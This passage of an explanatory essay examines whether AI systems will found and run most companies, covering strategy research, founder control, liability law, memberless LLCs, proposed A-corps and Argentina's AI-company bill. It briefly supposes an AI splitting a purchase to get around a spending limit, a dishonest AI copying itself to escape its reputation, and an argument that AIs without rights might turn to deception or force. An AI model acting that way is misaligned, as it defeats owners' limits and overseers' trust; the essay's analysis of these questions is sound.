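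The study also didn't include the best human founders. The three investors were current students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as banking and consulting. They judged other people's ideas from short summaries, which removed any advantage from meeting the founders or knowing the market. Still, the 2025 models did well at a task many people thought needed human intuition.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides strategic reasoning into four levels. The lowest is forecasting, which is what the tournament tested. The second is working out what a familiar action will cause, and the third is predicting the effect of an action that the company has never tried. The highest is inventing a new way of doing business, as Sam Walton did with Walmart. The Wright brothers' work also belongs at this level.

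Some other studies get closer to the middle levels. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on a business-school exercise in which the player divides money between a profitable existing business and an uncertain new technology. According to a summary by Csaszar and colleagues, the models did better than human players, but *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that the latest models had become worse at managing uncertainty. It also describes an experiment in which people and eight language models looked for past cases that resembled a business problem. People often missed useful comparisons but rarely chose misleading ones, while the models did the opposite. Avoiding misleading comparisons remains a human advantage that matters in business, because a founder who copies the wrong company can lose everything.

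None of these studies tests whether an AI can invent something like Walmart. But an AI may not need to reason as people do to do so. *Can AI Do Strategy?* points out that speech recognition improved when engineers relied less on linguists' theories and more on data. Inventing a business is harder to learn from data because results take years to arrive and few people try the same thing twice.

### If success is mostly luck

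Some people instead expect AI and humans to be about equally good at business. If luck decides which companies succeed, AI can't do much better than humans because skill makes little difference.

Researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives matter by estimating how much of the variation in companies' results is due to them. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor (1972), in *Leadership and Organizational Performance*, followed 167 large American companies over 20 years. After allowing for year, industry and company, they attributed 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to who was in charge. Alison Mackey (2008), in *The Effect of CEOs on Firm Performance*, used a different method and attributed about 29% of the variation in companies' profitability to the chief executive.

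Chance alone can produce an apparent effect of this kind. Suppose a company's profits vary randomly for 20 years, under four chief executives who serve five years each and have no influence at all. Some will still have better averages than others. The share of the variation that seems to depend on the chief executive will be, on average,

(4 − 1) / (20 − 1) ≈ 16%

Researchers still dispute how much CEOs affect company performance. Markus Fitza (2014) argued in the *Strategic Management Journal* that the effects found in earlier studies were hard to distinguish from chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin (2017) replied in the same journal that a better statistical method gave an effect much larger than chance. Fitza defended his conclusion that the effect was mostly luck.

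Even a tiny effect wouldn't show that AI and people are equally good, because these studies compare only people whom boards have already chosen to run large companies. Similarly, differences between pilots may explain very little about when airliners arrive, but it would matter a lot if a passenger took over. An AI could be much better or much worse than every chief executive in the sample.

If success is mostly luck, that strengthens the case for AI founders. Suppose one new company in 100 succeeds, whoever founds it, and a success is worth £2 million. Each attempt is worth £20,000 on average. A person who gives up a year's pay of £60,000 to try loses £40,000 on average. If an AI can make the same attempt for £10,000, its owner gains £10,000 on average. With 500 independent attempts, the owner spends £5 million, expects to get back £10 million, and has a 99% chance of at least one success.

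However, the calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. If 500 copies of one AI share a mistaken belief about the market, they could all fail. The 500th company also has to find customers as easily as the first. But the AI doesn't have to be better than a person, or anywhere near as good as Bezos. One reader of Byrnes's essay thinks today's language models could already outperform a whole management hierarchy in this way. Each decision would be worse than a top executive's, but the AI would make far more of them and wouldn't have managers with conflicting interests.

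## The view that people will choose to stay in charge

An AI that is better than anyone at business could still end up as an adviser, because people may not want to put it in charge. George's hope for AI that serves humanity depends on people making that choice. Byrnes calls the idea of founders who stay in charge and ask AI for advice "a really nice vision" and wishes he could believe it.

People may choose to stay in charge for practical reasons. Many people start companies because they want to be their own boss. Owners have money at risk and want a say in how the company uses it. Customers and investors want someone who will answer for mistakes. Developers can also try to build AI that stops when told to.

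The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a commercial reason in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. By control they mean audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, as well as a person approving decisions. In their view, badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so companies have a reason to control it even if no law requires them to. For example, a shop's founder would pay for software that stops an AI from ordering 30,000 bicycle lights instead of 3,000.

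This reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because the founder catches fewer mistakes for the same effort. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get far ahead of people at many real tasks. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. The success of language models at ranking crowdfunding projects, though a different task, makes that prediction look less certain. Many of the controls they describe would also leave the AI in charge of the company, since an AI with a spending limit and a circuit breaker can still decide what the shop sells.

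### AI built to defer

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Nobody can yet say how well models trained on the code will behave.

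Suppose an AI runs the light shop and may spend up to £5,000 without asking. The winter stock costs £9,000, and the founder is on a plane. The AI could split the purchase into two orders of £4,500. Under Microsoft's rules it should wait, even if the shop misses the start of the season.

That would reassure the founder, but could also lead them to hand over more. People check an employee's work closely when they don't trust that person to follow instructions. If an AI reliably respects limits and stops on request, its owner has less reason to review each decision beforehand, and may raise the limit to £50,000. AI that defers to people therefore makes it safer both to keep people in charge and to leave them out of most decisions.

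### What founders give up to keep control

Noam Wasserman, who taught at Harvard Business School, has studied how much founders value control. In 1997 Lew Cirne founded Wily Technology, a software company. Over the next two years he hired a team of fifty, raised two large rounds of investment and gave the investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive with Richard Williams, who led the company to a $375 million sale in 2006. Cirne admits he could never have created so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and made sure he kept control of the board.

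In *The founder's dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) described this as a choice between being "rich" and "king". Founders who give up more of their company can attract better partners, employees and investors, but those people often want power in return.

Wasserman (2017) tested this idea in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* with surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He then compared the points with the company's valuation at its latest round of investment. About half the companies answered the survey more than once, so he could also follow them over time.

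Wasserman's results imply that each extra point of founder control went with a valuation 14.6% lower when he follows the same companies and 18.0% lower when he uses every response. He gives the differences as 17.1% and 22.0%, but those percentages show how much higher the valuation is with one point less. He found no clear difference among companies up to two years old, which fits his view that founders are often the right people to develop a product but not always to build a large organisation around it.

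The study doesn't establish that founders lower a company's value by keeping control. Investors may demand power mainly in companies that they already expect to become valuable, and Wasserman says that his tests don't assume either direction of cause. A founder who keeps control can also end up richer even if the company is worth less. A founder who owns half of an £8.5 million company has £4.25 million, while one who gave up control and owns 30% of a £10 million company has £3 million. Wasserman measured the value of companies and left the value of founders' stakes to later research.

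More direct evidence that people give up income to be in charge comes from a 2000 study by the economist Barton Hamilton, which Wasserman cites. It found that self-employed people earned less on average than people in paid jobs, both at first and later on. Self-employed people under-report their income, but correcting for that narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hamilton suggested that the self-employed accept lower earnings in return for being their own boss.

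Many founders also stay in charge despite the cost of keeping control. In Wasserman's sample, the median company was 5.9 years old, and 49% of the companies still had a founder as chief executive. If handing a company to an AI raised its value by only 15% or 20%, many founders would probably refuse. For the economic case for AI-run companies to hold, the advantage would have to be much larger or keep compounding.

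But founders often don't get to choose. In the video *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman says that almost half of founders are no longer chief executive after about four years, and that three quarters of those were fired from the post. Investors share in the profits but get none of the pleasure of being in charge. A board that replaced Cirne with a more experienced manager could replace that manager with an AI for the same reason. Founders can protect themselves by funding growth without outside investors, but this limits how many companies they can keep control of and how large those companies become.

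Some people think owners don't want human staff at all. The security specialist Daniel Miessler argues that companies have never wanted to pay people and would rather do all the work themselves (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*). He expects a few people to remain to improve the AI and hold it accountable, and perhaps a few exceptional managers, though not necessarily after AI becomes superintelligent. He treats management as one more cost, which fits investors with shares in many companies much better than founders who have spent years building their own.

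### "Everything, Inc."

Byrnes accepts that lots of people might run their own companies with AI advice and create great businesses. But he replies that sooner or later somebody will wonder why they should create one great business when they could create 100,000 at the same time, so his argument doesn't require most founders to change their minds.

He imagines that this person starts "Everything, Inc.", a conglomerate with millions of AIs that look for opportunities and found, staff and run tens of thousands of ventures. One AI uses robots to build solar cells in the desert. Another runs biology experiments and patents the results. A third buys land and gets permits for a petrol station in Hoboken, New Jersey, while others design better AIs and robots. The profits pay for more chips to run more AIs, which found more companies, and the owner becomes the world's first quadrillionaire.

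Everyone else can stay in charge of their own companies and still end up with a tiny share of the economy. Everything, Inc. could account for most new companies by founding so many, but it would have to keep growing to take most of the revenue. If its revenue started at £1 million a year and doubled every year, it would reach £100 trillion, roughly what the whole world now produces annually, in just under 27 years. That would give other people time to copy it and to organise against it.

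Byrnes calls the story a caricature and says the same thing could happen gradually across many companies. Each could give its AIs slightly more freedom than its competitors do, without anyone intending to create an economy run by AI. This version is more believable because it doesn't depend on one company overcoming everybody else's resistance.

One of the four objections he considers is that nobody in the world would want to start such a company. He answers that people don't leave trillion-dollar bills lying on the ground. This is convincing about motives, since some of Wasserman's founders gave up control for much smaller sums, and only a few people need to feel the same way. But it doesn't show that such companies could make that much money, which depends on how good the AI is and on who will do business with it.

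Another objection is that developers will design AI that can only assist people. Byrnes asks who would make all of them do this. Microsoft's code covers only its own models, and a competitor can ignore it. Once somebody discovers how to build an AI that can act by itself, he expects scientific curiosity and the money at stake to lead someone to put the software on the internet sooner or later. Preventing that would take unprecedented restrictions on research, which he thinks George would strongly oppose. Byrnes also expects future AI to need far less computing power than today's language models, which would make such restrictions harder to enforce. If he is wrong and the best AI keeps needing enormous data centres, only a few companies could build it, and they could reach an agreement more easily.

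Even a successful agreement might not keep AI in the role of adviser. If an AI only answered questions, somebody could still write a short program that asks it what the light shop should do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The AI would then be running the shop. To prevent this, the AI would have to detect how people were using its advice and refuse to continue, and such an AI is much harder to design than one that simply lacks the ability to act.

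Governments could also outlaw companies like Everything, Inc., though Byrnes expects people to find ways around any such law.

The last objection is that the AIs would still be tools of the people at the company's headquarters. Byrnes imagines working there after everything has gone well. The AIs do things he would approve of if he had unlimited time to investigate, which he doesn't. If he questioned their decisions, he would slow them down and make their choices worse, like an incompetent micromanager. A competitor that interfered less would then take his company's customers.

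Human interference makes some decisions worse and not others, but people would have too little time to oversee every venture closely. If 100 employees each work 2,000 hours a year and the company has 100,000 ventures, they can spend two hours a year on each. That is enough to check whether a venture made money and whether customers complained, but far too little to judge whether it should have entered the solar business.

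The people at headquarters could still have real power. They could forbid every venture to sell tobacco, set a minimum wage for human staff and close any venture that broke the rules. This might satisfy Microsoft's demand for human control. But the AIs would run the ventures, because they would make the ongoing decisions. They would also have identified the opportunities and committed the money, so the owner would have founded Everything, Inc. but not the ventures inside it.

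The power to stop a venture is also useful only if the owner knows when to use it and can accept the consequences. A petrol station is easy to close, but if 5,000 ventures depend on a single AI-run supplier, closing it could stop all of them, so the owner might tolerate behaviour that would be unacceptable in a small company. It is reasonable to hope that people will set the goals and keep an off switch, but this does not justify answering "no" to Byrnes's question, because AIs could still found and run almost every company under those conditions.

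### Whether one company would be enough

To become rich, Everything, Inc. needs customers, suppliers and, at least in the beginning, someone to fund it. If enough of them refuse to deal with it, the person who wants 100,000 businesses will see them all fail.

Customers would have to be very determined to keep people in charge of companies. Suppose a light costs £30 from a human-run shop and £24 from an AI-run one. Some people will pay the extra £6, as some now pay more for fair-trade coffee. If people who account for 30% of all spending refuse to buy from AI-run companies at any price, those companies can't take more than 70% of revenue, but they could still be 99% of companies by number. These customers would also have to avoid human-run companies with AI-run suppliers. The human-run shop may buy its lights from an AI-run factory, which in turn buys plastic from another AI-run company, and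 customers can't easily find this out.

The economist Alex Imas told Lichtenberg that people in technology like to think about supply and that nobody talks about demand. He argued that if nobody works, nobody has the money to buy what companies make. This is a problem for an economy in which AI has replaced most workers, but it wouldn't stop the first Everything, Inc., which could sell to people who earn wages elsewhere.

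Suppliers and lenders could do more to keep people in charge, and fewer of them would need to act. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, and if all of them refused to sell to Everything, Inc., it couldn't keep adding AIs. Lenders could require a person to approve every large purchase. The founders Wasserman studied lost control because they depended on other people's resources, and an AI-run company might fail to gain control for the same reason. But a chip maker that refuses to sell loses what could be its best customer, and a lender's conditions last only until the company can pay for its own growth. Refusal therefore works best early on, when Everything, Inc. depends more on suppliers and lenders than they do on it.

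A single adopter is therefore enough only if that company can find willing partners in every part of its supply chain. It doesn't need most people's approval. In a world with many banks and manufacturers, a few willing ones would be enough, unless some essential product comes from a very small group of suppliers who all refuse.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Lenders and customers may refuse to deal with AI because they want somebody to bear the consequences when a promise fails, which would be a better reason than dislike. Andrew D'Souza makes this argument in *Principals* (2026), an essay on the website of the AI company Boardy. He writes that an agent acts for someone else, while a principal acts for itself, and that only a principal can take responsibility.

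His example is a man in British Columbia who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could pay full price and claim the discount afterwards. This was wrong, and the airline refused to refund him. Before a tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member called this argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay.

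The case shows that people need somebody to take responsibility for what an AI tells them, but not that a person has to make the decisions. The man got his money because a tribunal could order Air Canada to pay and the company had the money, and he would have got it even if an AI had been running the airline. Everything, Inc. could pay its customers in the same way, or buy insurance.

If the petrol station in Hoboken explodes and kills someone, compensation won't be enough, and people will want to know who ignored the warning signs. A human chief executive can lose a career or go to prison, and fear of this gives them a reason to check what the company is doing. Human leadership is therefore easier to defend in dangerous businesses than in selling bicycle lights. But the threat helps only if the chief executive can follow the AI's decisions. Punishing someone who had two hours a year to look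 at the petrol station would satisfy people's anger but do little to prevent another explosion.

D'Souza also starts from the need for responsibility but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI should become a principal, with its own money and reputation at stake, and he expects this to begin in 2027. At present, he says, people trust an AI agent only as far as they trust whoever it represents. An agent that always serves its owner gives the other party to a deal no reason to trust it. An AI principal would deal with investors, employees and customers in its own name and lose its own money when it made a mistake.

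Money could do part of this job. If an AI set aside £1 million to cover its mistakes, a customer who lost £50,000 could recover it, but victims of a £3 million accident would be £2 million short. Reputation is less reliable, because a dishonest AI might copy itself and start again under a new name, whereas a person who cheats customers has only one life in which to rebuild trust. Customers would need some way to connect the copy to the original. The threat of losing money or reputation also has to affect what the AI does, which depends on how its developers built it.

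D'Souza's proposal also conflicts with the hope that AI will defer to people. He describes a principal that answers to many stakeholders and has no master, whereas Microsoft wants its models to accept human control even when this means failing at the task. An AI that obeys shutdown orders can't guarantee its promises to customers, because its owner can stop it at any time. The customers would still have to rely on the owner, as the man in British Columbia relied on Air Canada.

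## The view that law will keep companies in human hands

Even if owners, customers and lenders were all willing to leave business to AI, governments could forbid it. Company law already reserves some posts for people, and legislatures could reserve more. Byrnes thinks such laws would fail even if every country passed and enforced them, because a company could let AI make all its decisions and pay a person to sign the paperwork. He also expects some AI-controlled organisations to operate without a registered company.

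### Who may hold a company's posts

The table gives the main rules for four common kinds of company. A natural person is a human being. A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

| Company | Who may direct or manage it | Who may own it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Only natural persons may be directors (General Corporation Law, § 141(b)) | People or legal entities |
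| Delaware LLC | People or legal entities may be managers (LLC Act, § 18-101) | People or legal entities |
| UK private company | At least one director must be a natural person (Companies Act 2006, s. 155) | People or legal entities |
| German GmbH | Only natural persons with full legal capacity may be managing directors (GmbH Act, § 6(2)) | People or legal entities |

Software can't fill any of these roles in its own name because it isn't a legal person. But the rules restrict who can hold these titles more than who makes the decisions. A Delaware board can direct the business while others manage it, so it can delegate pricing and purchasing to software much as it would to staff.

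Sections 173 and 174 of the Companies Act also require British directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A director who signs whatever an AI proposes probably breaches both duties. But Parliament wrote these duties to protect owners and creditors, not to keep people in charge. Directors owe them to the company, so as a rule only the company or its liquidator can sue. Nobody will complain if the founder of the light shop and the aunt like the AI's work and the shop pays its debts.

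Some American states have started to legislate on AI directly. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against granting it legal personhood, and Utah did the same in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by barring AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and by making owners and users responsible for the harm it causes. A Missouri bill from the same year has similar terms. Under the Ohio bill, the light shop couldn't name an AI as its chief executive, but the founder could keep the title and carry out every recommendation the AI made.

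### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software control a company without any human owner. His method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person writes an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
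4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The software still isn't a legal person, but the company is, and the operating agreement turns the software's decisions into the company's.

The last step is the doubtful one. Many states have adopted versions of a uniform LLC act that dissolves a company after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override most of the act, including the 90-day rule, which isn't on the act's list of exceptions. Delaware's statute is less helpful to him because it dissolves a memberless company unless somebody joins in time. Two companies might get around this by each becoming the other's sole member, which would leave both without a human owner.

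The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts wouldn't accept a reading so far from what legislators intended. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered that critics overestimate how easy it is to challenge a structure that follows the wording of the statute, and that judges would struggle to say how much automation is too much. His argument depends on the statutes' current wording, so a legislature that disliked the result could prevent it by adding one sentence requiring a human member.

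In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, because there would be nobody to imprison. He thought governments would struggle to stop them, because American states don't know who controls the companies they register and a company can quickly move its registration elsewhere.

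Most people who start a company want its profits, so they have no reason to withdraw from it. Memberless companies would therefore stay rare unless having no owner brought some advantage. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes a tax advantage. He imagines a program that files simple tax returns for a fee and whose owner nobody can trace. It pays no tax on its income, so it can charge less than traceable competitors, and customers who see no difference in the service will choose the cheaper one. A program with no owner could charge even less, because it needs only enough money to pay for its computing.

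Fagan proposes giving every such program an owner. If someone can trace a program to its originator, it belongs to the originator, just as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If nobody can, and it runs on a server that only one person uses, it belongs to that person. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. People would willingly capture a profitable tax program, but not one that causes more trouble than it earns, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay bounties for capturing the unprofitable ones.

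These rules would give the tax authority someone to bill and victims someone to sue, but they wouldn't put a person in charge. The new owner of the tax program could leave it running as before.

### Working out which AI did it

Even when every AI has an owner, it can be hard to find out which AI caused a harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who sends three AI agents to research a market, design a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. One may break a website's terms, another may copy a patented design, and the third may mislead investors with its forecasts. None of the agents is a legal person, and it isn't clear when the founder is legally responsible for what they do.

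In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a more complicated case, set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the AI that approved the connection.

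The paper separates the problem of connecting each action to a person, which it calls thin identity, from the problem of picking out an AI with stable goals, which it calls thick identity. Solving the second lets a penalty fall on whatever made the decision, which matters because owners can't watch everything. If a Walmart employee attacked a customer and courts could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason to hold back.

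Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. The owners would have to appear in a public registry. They would give a managing AI a secret cryptographic key, which works like a signature nobody else can forge. The managing AI could then issue narrower permissions to other AIs, so that one copy could read the network settings and another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. Anything signed with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act, so a court would not have to decide whether seventeen copies of an AI are one AI or seventeen.

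The proposal uses the key for thin identity and property for thick identity. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a court can take both from an A-corp that causes harm. The managing AI therefore has a reason to share its key only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that share keys carelessly will lose their assets and fail, and the survivors will behave like single agents with consistent goals. This requires only that an AI pursues goals and can predict that it will fail without resources, not that it feels fear or greed.

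How well the threat works depends on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose it can gain *G* by cheating, in a form that no court can recover, and will lose *L* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*

An A-corp with assets of £1 million has no reason to cheat for £50,000 if it has more than a 5% chance of losing everything. One with assets of £20,000 would gain from cheating even if courts caught it every time. Under the proposal, owners have limited liability, so they normally lose only what they put in, though courts could make them pay more if they had left the A-corp with too little money. A minimum capital requirement would make the threat of losing everything a more reliable deterrent. But no amount of capital would deter an AI that could achieve its goal with a single harmful act, and the paper lists such catastrophes among the objections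 it must answer.

A-corps would also have to be compulsory to be of much use. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to make AIs register before they take economically significant actions, and to make businesses check that they have.

The proposal is meant to make AI-run companies accountable rather than to keep people in charge of them. If governments adopted it, companies with human owners and AI managers would become an ordinary legal form, and the law would help bring about the economy that Byrnes asks about.

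### Whether AIs should own companies

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, goes further in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that AIs with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and choose whom they work for. In his view, an AI without any of these rights has no lawful way to pursue its goals, so deception or force may be its best option. An AI that can earn and trade benefits from a stable legal system and has something to lose by attacking it. D'Souza's AI principals would also need these rights.

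In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned against making AIs legal persons, because people would use them to escape their own liabilities and anyone an AI harmed might have nobody to hold to account. That year, the European Parliament suggested studying whether to give the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the European Commission didn't pursue it.

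A further worry is that AIs could gain power by accumulating wealth. An AI that owns what it earns doesn't retire or leave its money to heirs. If it starts with £1 million and earns 5% a year, it will have more than £17 billion after 200 years, and the courts would protect its right to all of it. Companies and foundations can also last for centuries, but so far people have always decided how to use their money.

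Barnett's bargain makes sense only for AIs that have their own goals and the power to act on them. If developers succeed in building AI that reliably defers to people, as Microsoft's draft code intends, there is no conflict for property rights to reduce. If they fail so badly that an AI can take what it wants, it would gain little from trading. His argument best fits a period when AIs are strong enough to cause serious trouble but too weak to win. AIs can run companies before any of this is settled, because a human can own the company.

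### Whether a signature is enough

Byrnes's frontmen have many predecessors. In the 1990s, thousands of British companies appointed directors who lived on Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 inhabitants. Andrew Edwards, who reviewed the islands' financial regulation for the British government in 1998, estimated that Sark's residents held about 15,000 directorships. An English court later disqualified one Sark director who had held more than a thousand directorships, but by then the practice was widespread.

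*Global Shell Games*, an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how easily a customer can set up a company without revealing who is behind it. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 e-mails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. Of the firms' replies, 48% contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The researchers varied the e-mails at random. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to.

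At the 22% rate, a customer who received ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one firm that asked for no documents, if the firms acted independently. An AI could easily write that many e-mails. But the researchers published their results between 2012 and 2014, and several countries have tightened their rules since. They also stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

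Registers of company owners were supposed to end this kind of secrecy, but their record is poor. Delaware's filing for a new LLC doesn't include its owners. American companies were about to start reporting their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to member states' registers in 2022. Britain has had a public register since 2016, but in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners on it listed as under the age of two. Since November 2025 Britain has required directors to verify their identity, which should remove such entries, but a director whose identity is verified may still not make any of the company's decisions.

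When they have a reason to, courts can look beyond who signed a decision to who made it. Britain can tax a foreign company as a resident if the people who really control it do so from Britain. In *Laerstate* (2009), a tribunal examined a Dutch company whose director had signed what its owner, Dieter Bock, had already decided. It ruled that the company was run from wherever Bock made the decisions, because a director who lacks the minimum information needed for a decision hasn't made it. A law against AI-run companies would need a test close to that one. But in *Wood v Holden* (2006), the Court of Appeal accepted that directors who signed papers drafted by outside advisers had made the decision themselves. A frontman who reads a one-page summary from the AI and agrees with it might well pass such a test.

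American medicine has faced the same problem for longer. Many states allow only doctors to own medical practices, so that investors can't put profit before patients. Investors respond by setting up a management company. A friendly doctor owns all the shares in the practice and signs a long contract with the management company, which supplies the staff and offices, negotiates with insurers and collects large fees. A second agreement often lets the management company replace the doctor with another owner for a token price. The investors therefore have much of the power and money, even though the doctor legally owns the practice.

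Oregon tried to close this gap in 2025. Its Senate Bill 951 restricts agreements that let a management company replace the owner at will, and lists decisions the company may not control, such as hiring doctors, setting prices and deciding how long doctors spend with patients. Existing practices have until 2029 to comply. A law on AI could likewise name the decisions a person must make, rather than the post a person must hold. Even a rule that people evade can achieve something. Investors took over much of the business side of medicine, but doctors still diagnose and treat the patients.

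Byrnes is therefore largely right about laws that only require a human name. His claim is weaker for laws that make the named person responsible for particular decisions, because that person then takes a risk by signing.

### Making the frontman expensive

The cost of frontmen depends on how many companies each one may serve. In the earlier example, AIs found 99 million companies in a year. If each frontman can be a director of 2,000 companies, fewer than 50,000 people are enough. India allows a person to be a director of at most 20 companies at a time, and under that limit the same companies would need almost five million people. At £500 a company, each of them would earn £10,000 a year for very little work, so there would be plenty of applicants.

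Personal liability raises the price of hiring a frontman much more. If a frontman has a 1% chance each year of having to pay £500,000, the job costs them £5,000 a year on average. A sensible person would ask for more than that, and would also want to know what the AI was doing. A profitable factory could afford this, but a tiny online shop couldn't. Companies would therefore look for frontmen with nothing to lose, so the law would have to add prison sentences, bans on future directorships or compulsory insurance.

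British banks already work under a rule of this kind. Regulators approve senior managers individually and can fine them. In 2018 a botched computer migration locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that a supplier was ready. That was his job, even though he hadn't written the software. Someone who had to answer for an AI in the same way would have to check its work before signing off on it.

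Liability and insurance don't necessarily favour human decisions, however. Insurers want fewer and smaller claims, so if AI managers turned out to cause fewer accidents than people, insurers would charge human-run companies more and might insist that a person never overrule the AI.

Governments could also act through the businesses that an AI-run company needs for banking, payments and computing power. Arbel and colleagues would shut unregistered AIs out of the financial system and make businesses that fail to check them share the liability. This is a better reply to Byrnes than a rule about directors, since it also covers organisations that never registered a company. But it works better for making AIs register than for keeping them out of management. The light shop's bank sees the same payments whether the founder or the AI chose them, and a computing provider can't easily tell whether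 an AI is advising or deciding.

### Profitable activities that law has held back

Byrnes's rule that enormously profitable things eventually happen has an exception for countervailing forces, and law has sometimes been one. The United States banned the sale of human organs in 1984, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Tens of thousands of Americans are waiting for a kidney, and many would pay a great deal for one. Yet nearly every country has such a ban, with Iran the main exception, and a 2007 World Health Organization estimate put trafficking at 5–10% of kidney transplants worldwide.

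The illegal kidney trade has frontmen too. Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, who pleaded guilty in 2011 to brokering kidney sales in the United States, helped donors and patients pretend to be friends or relatives. The ban on kidney sales still holds in most cases, because every transplant needs a surgeon, a hospital and weeks of tests, and the professionals involved would risk their careers. Many of them also find the trade repugnant. Buying a kidney illegally also doesn't help the buyer to buy more, whereas a company that profits from breaking a ban on AI managers can spend the money on growth.

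Online poker is closer to the AI case because it doesn't require an operating theatre. In 2006 Congress made it illegal for unlawful gambling sites to accept payments from Americans. PartyGaming, a market leader listed on the London Stock Exchange, had the most need of a good reputation and immediately closed its American business. Its privately owned rival PokerStars took the risk of staying and gained many of the customers. Prosecutors didn't seize its website until 2011.

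Enforcement of a ban on AI-run companies would probably be similarly uneven. Banks, hospitals and airlines are licensed and inspected, and have a lot to lose, so a law could keep people in charge of them for a long time. Such a law would be much harder to enforce against a business that consists of a website and a few suppliers. If "almost all companies" refers to the number of companies rather than their share of revenue, these small businesses matter more than the large ones.

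### Countries that allow what others forbid

Any country that permits AI-run companies while others ban them can hope to collect fees and taxes and attract investment. In the United States, Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members can leave some or all of the management to software. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes an attempt to go further, a bill President Javier Milei sent to Argentina's Senate in May 2026 to create a legal category for AI-operated businesses. Under the bill, AI agents or robots could sign contracts and hold assets for a company that might have no shareholders.

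Even this bill didn't remove people completely. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), its most autonomous form of company still needed a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature and, when it was formed, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

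The government retreated two months later. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, had promised an amendment to make a natural or legal person responsible for every automated company. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out companies with no human involvement. That depends on the final wording. A legal person can be another company, so the amendment would guarantee human involvement only if that company were required to have a human. La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026) noted that Milei had proudly shared an article that attacked the plan. The bill was still in committee in late September, when Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) quoted the campaigner Oscar Soria calling AI personhood irresponsible and dangerous.

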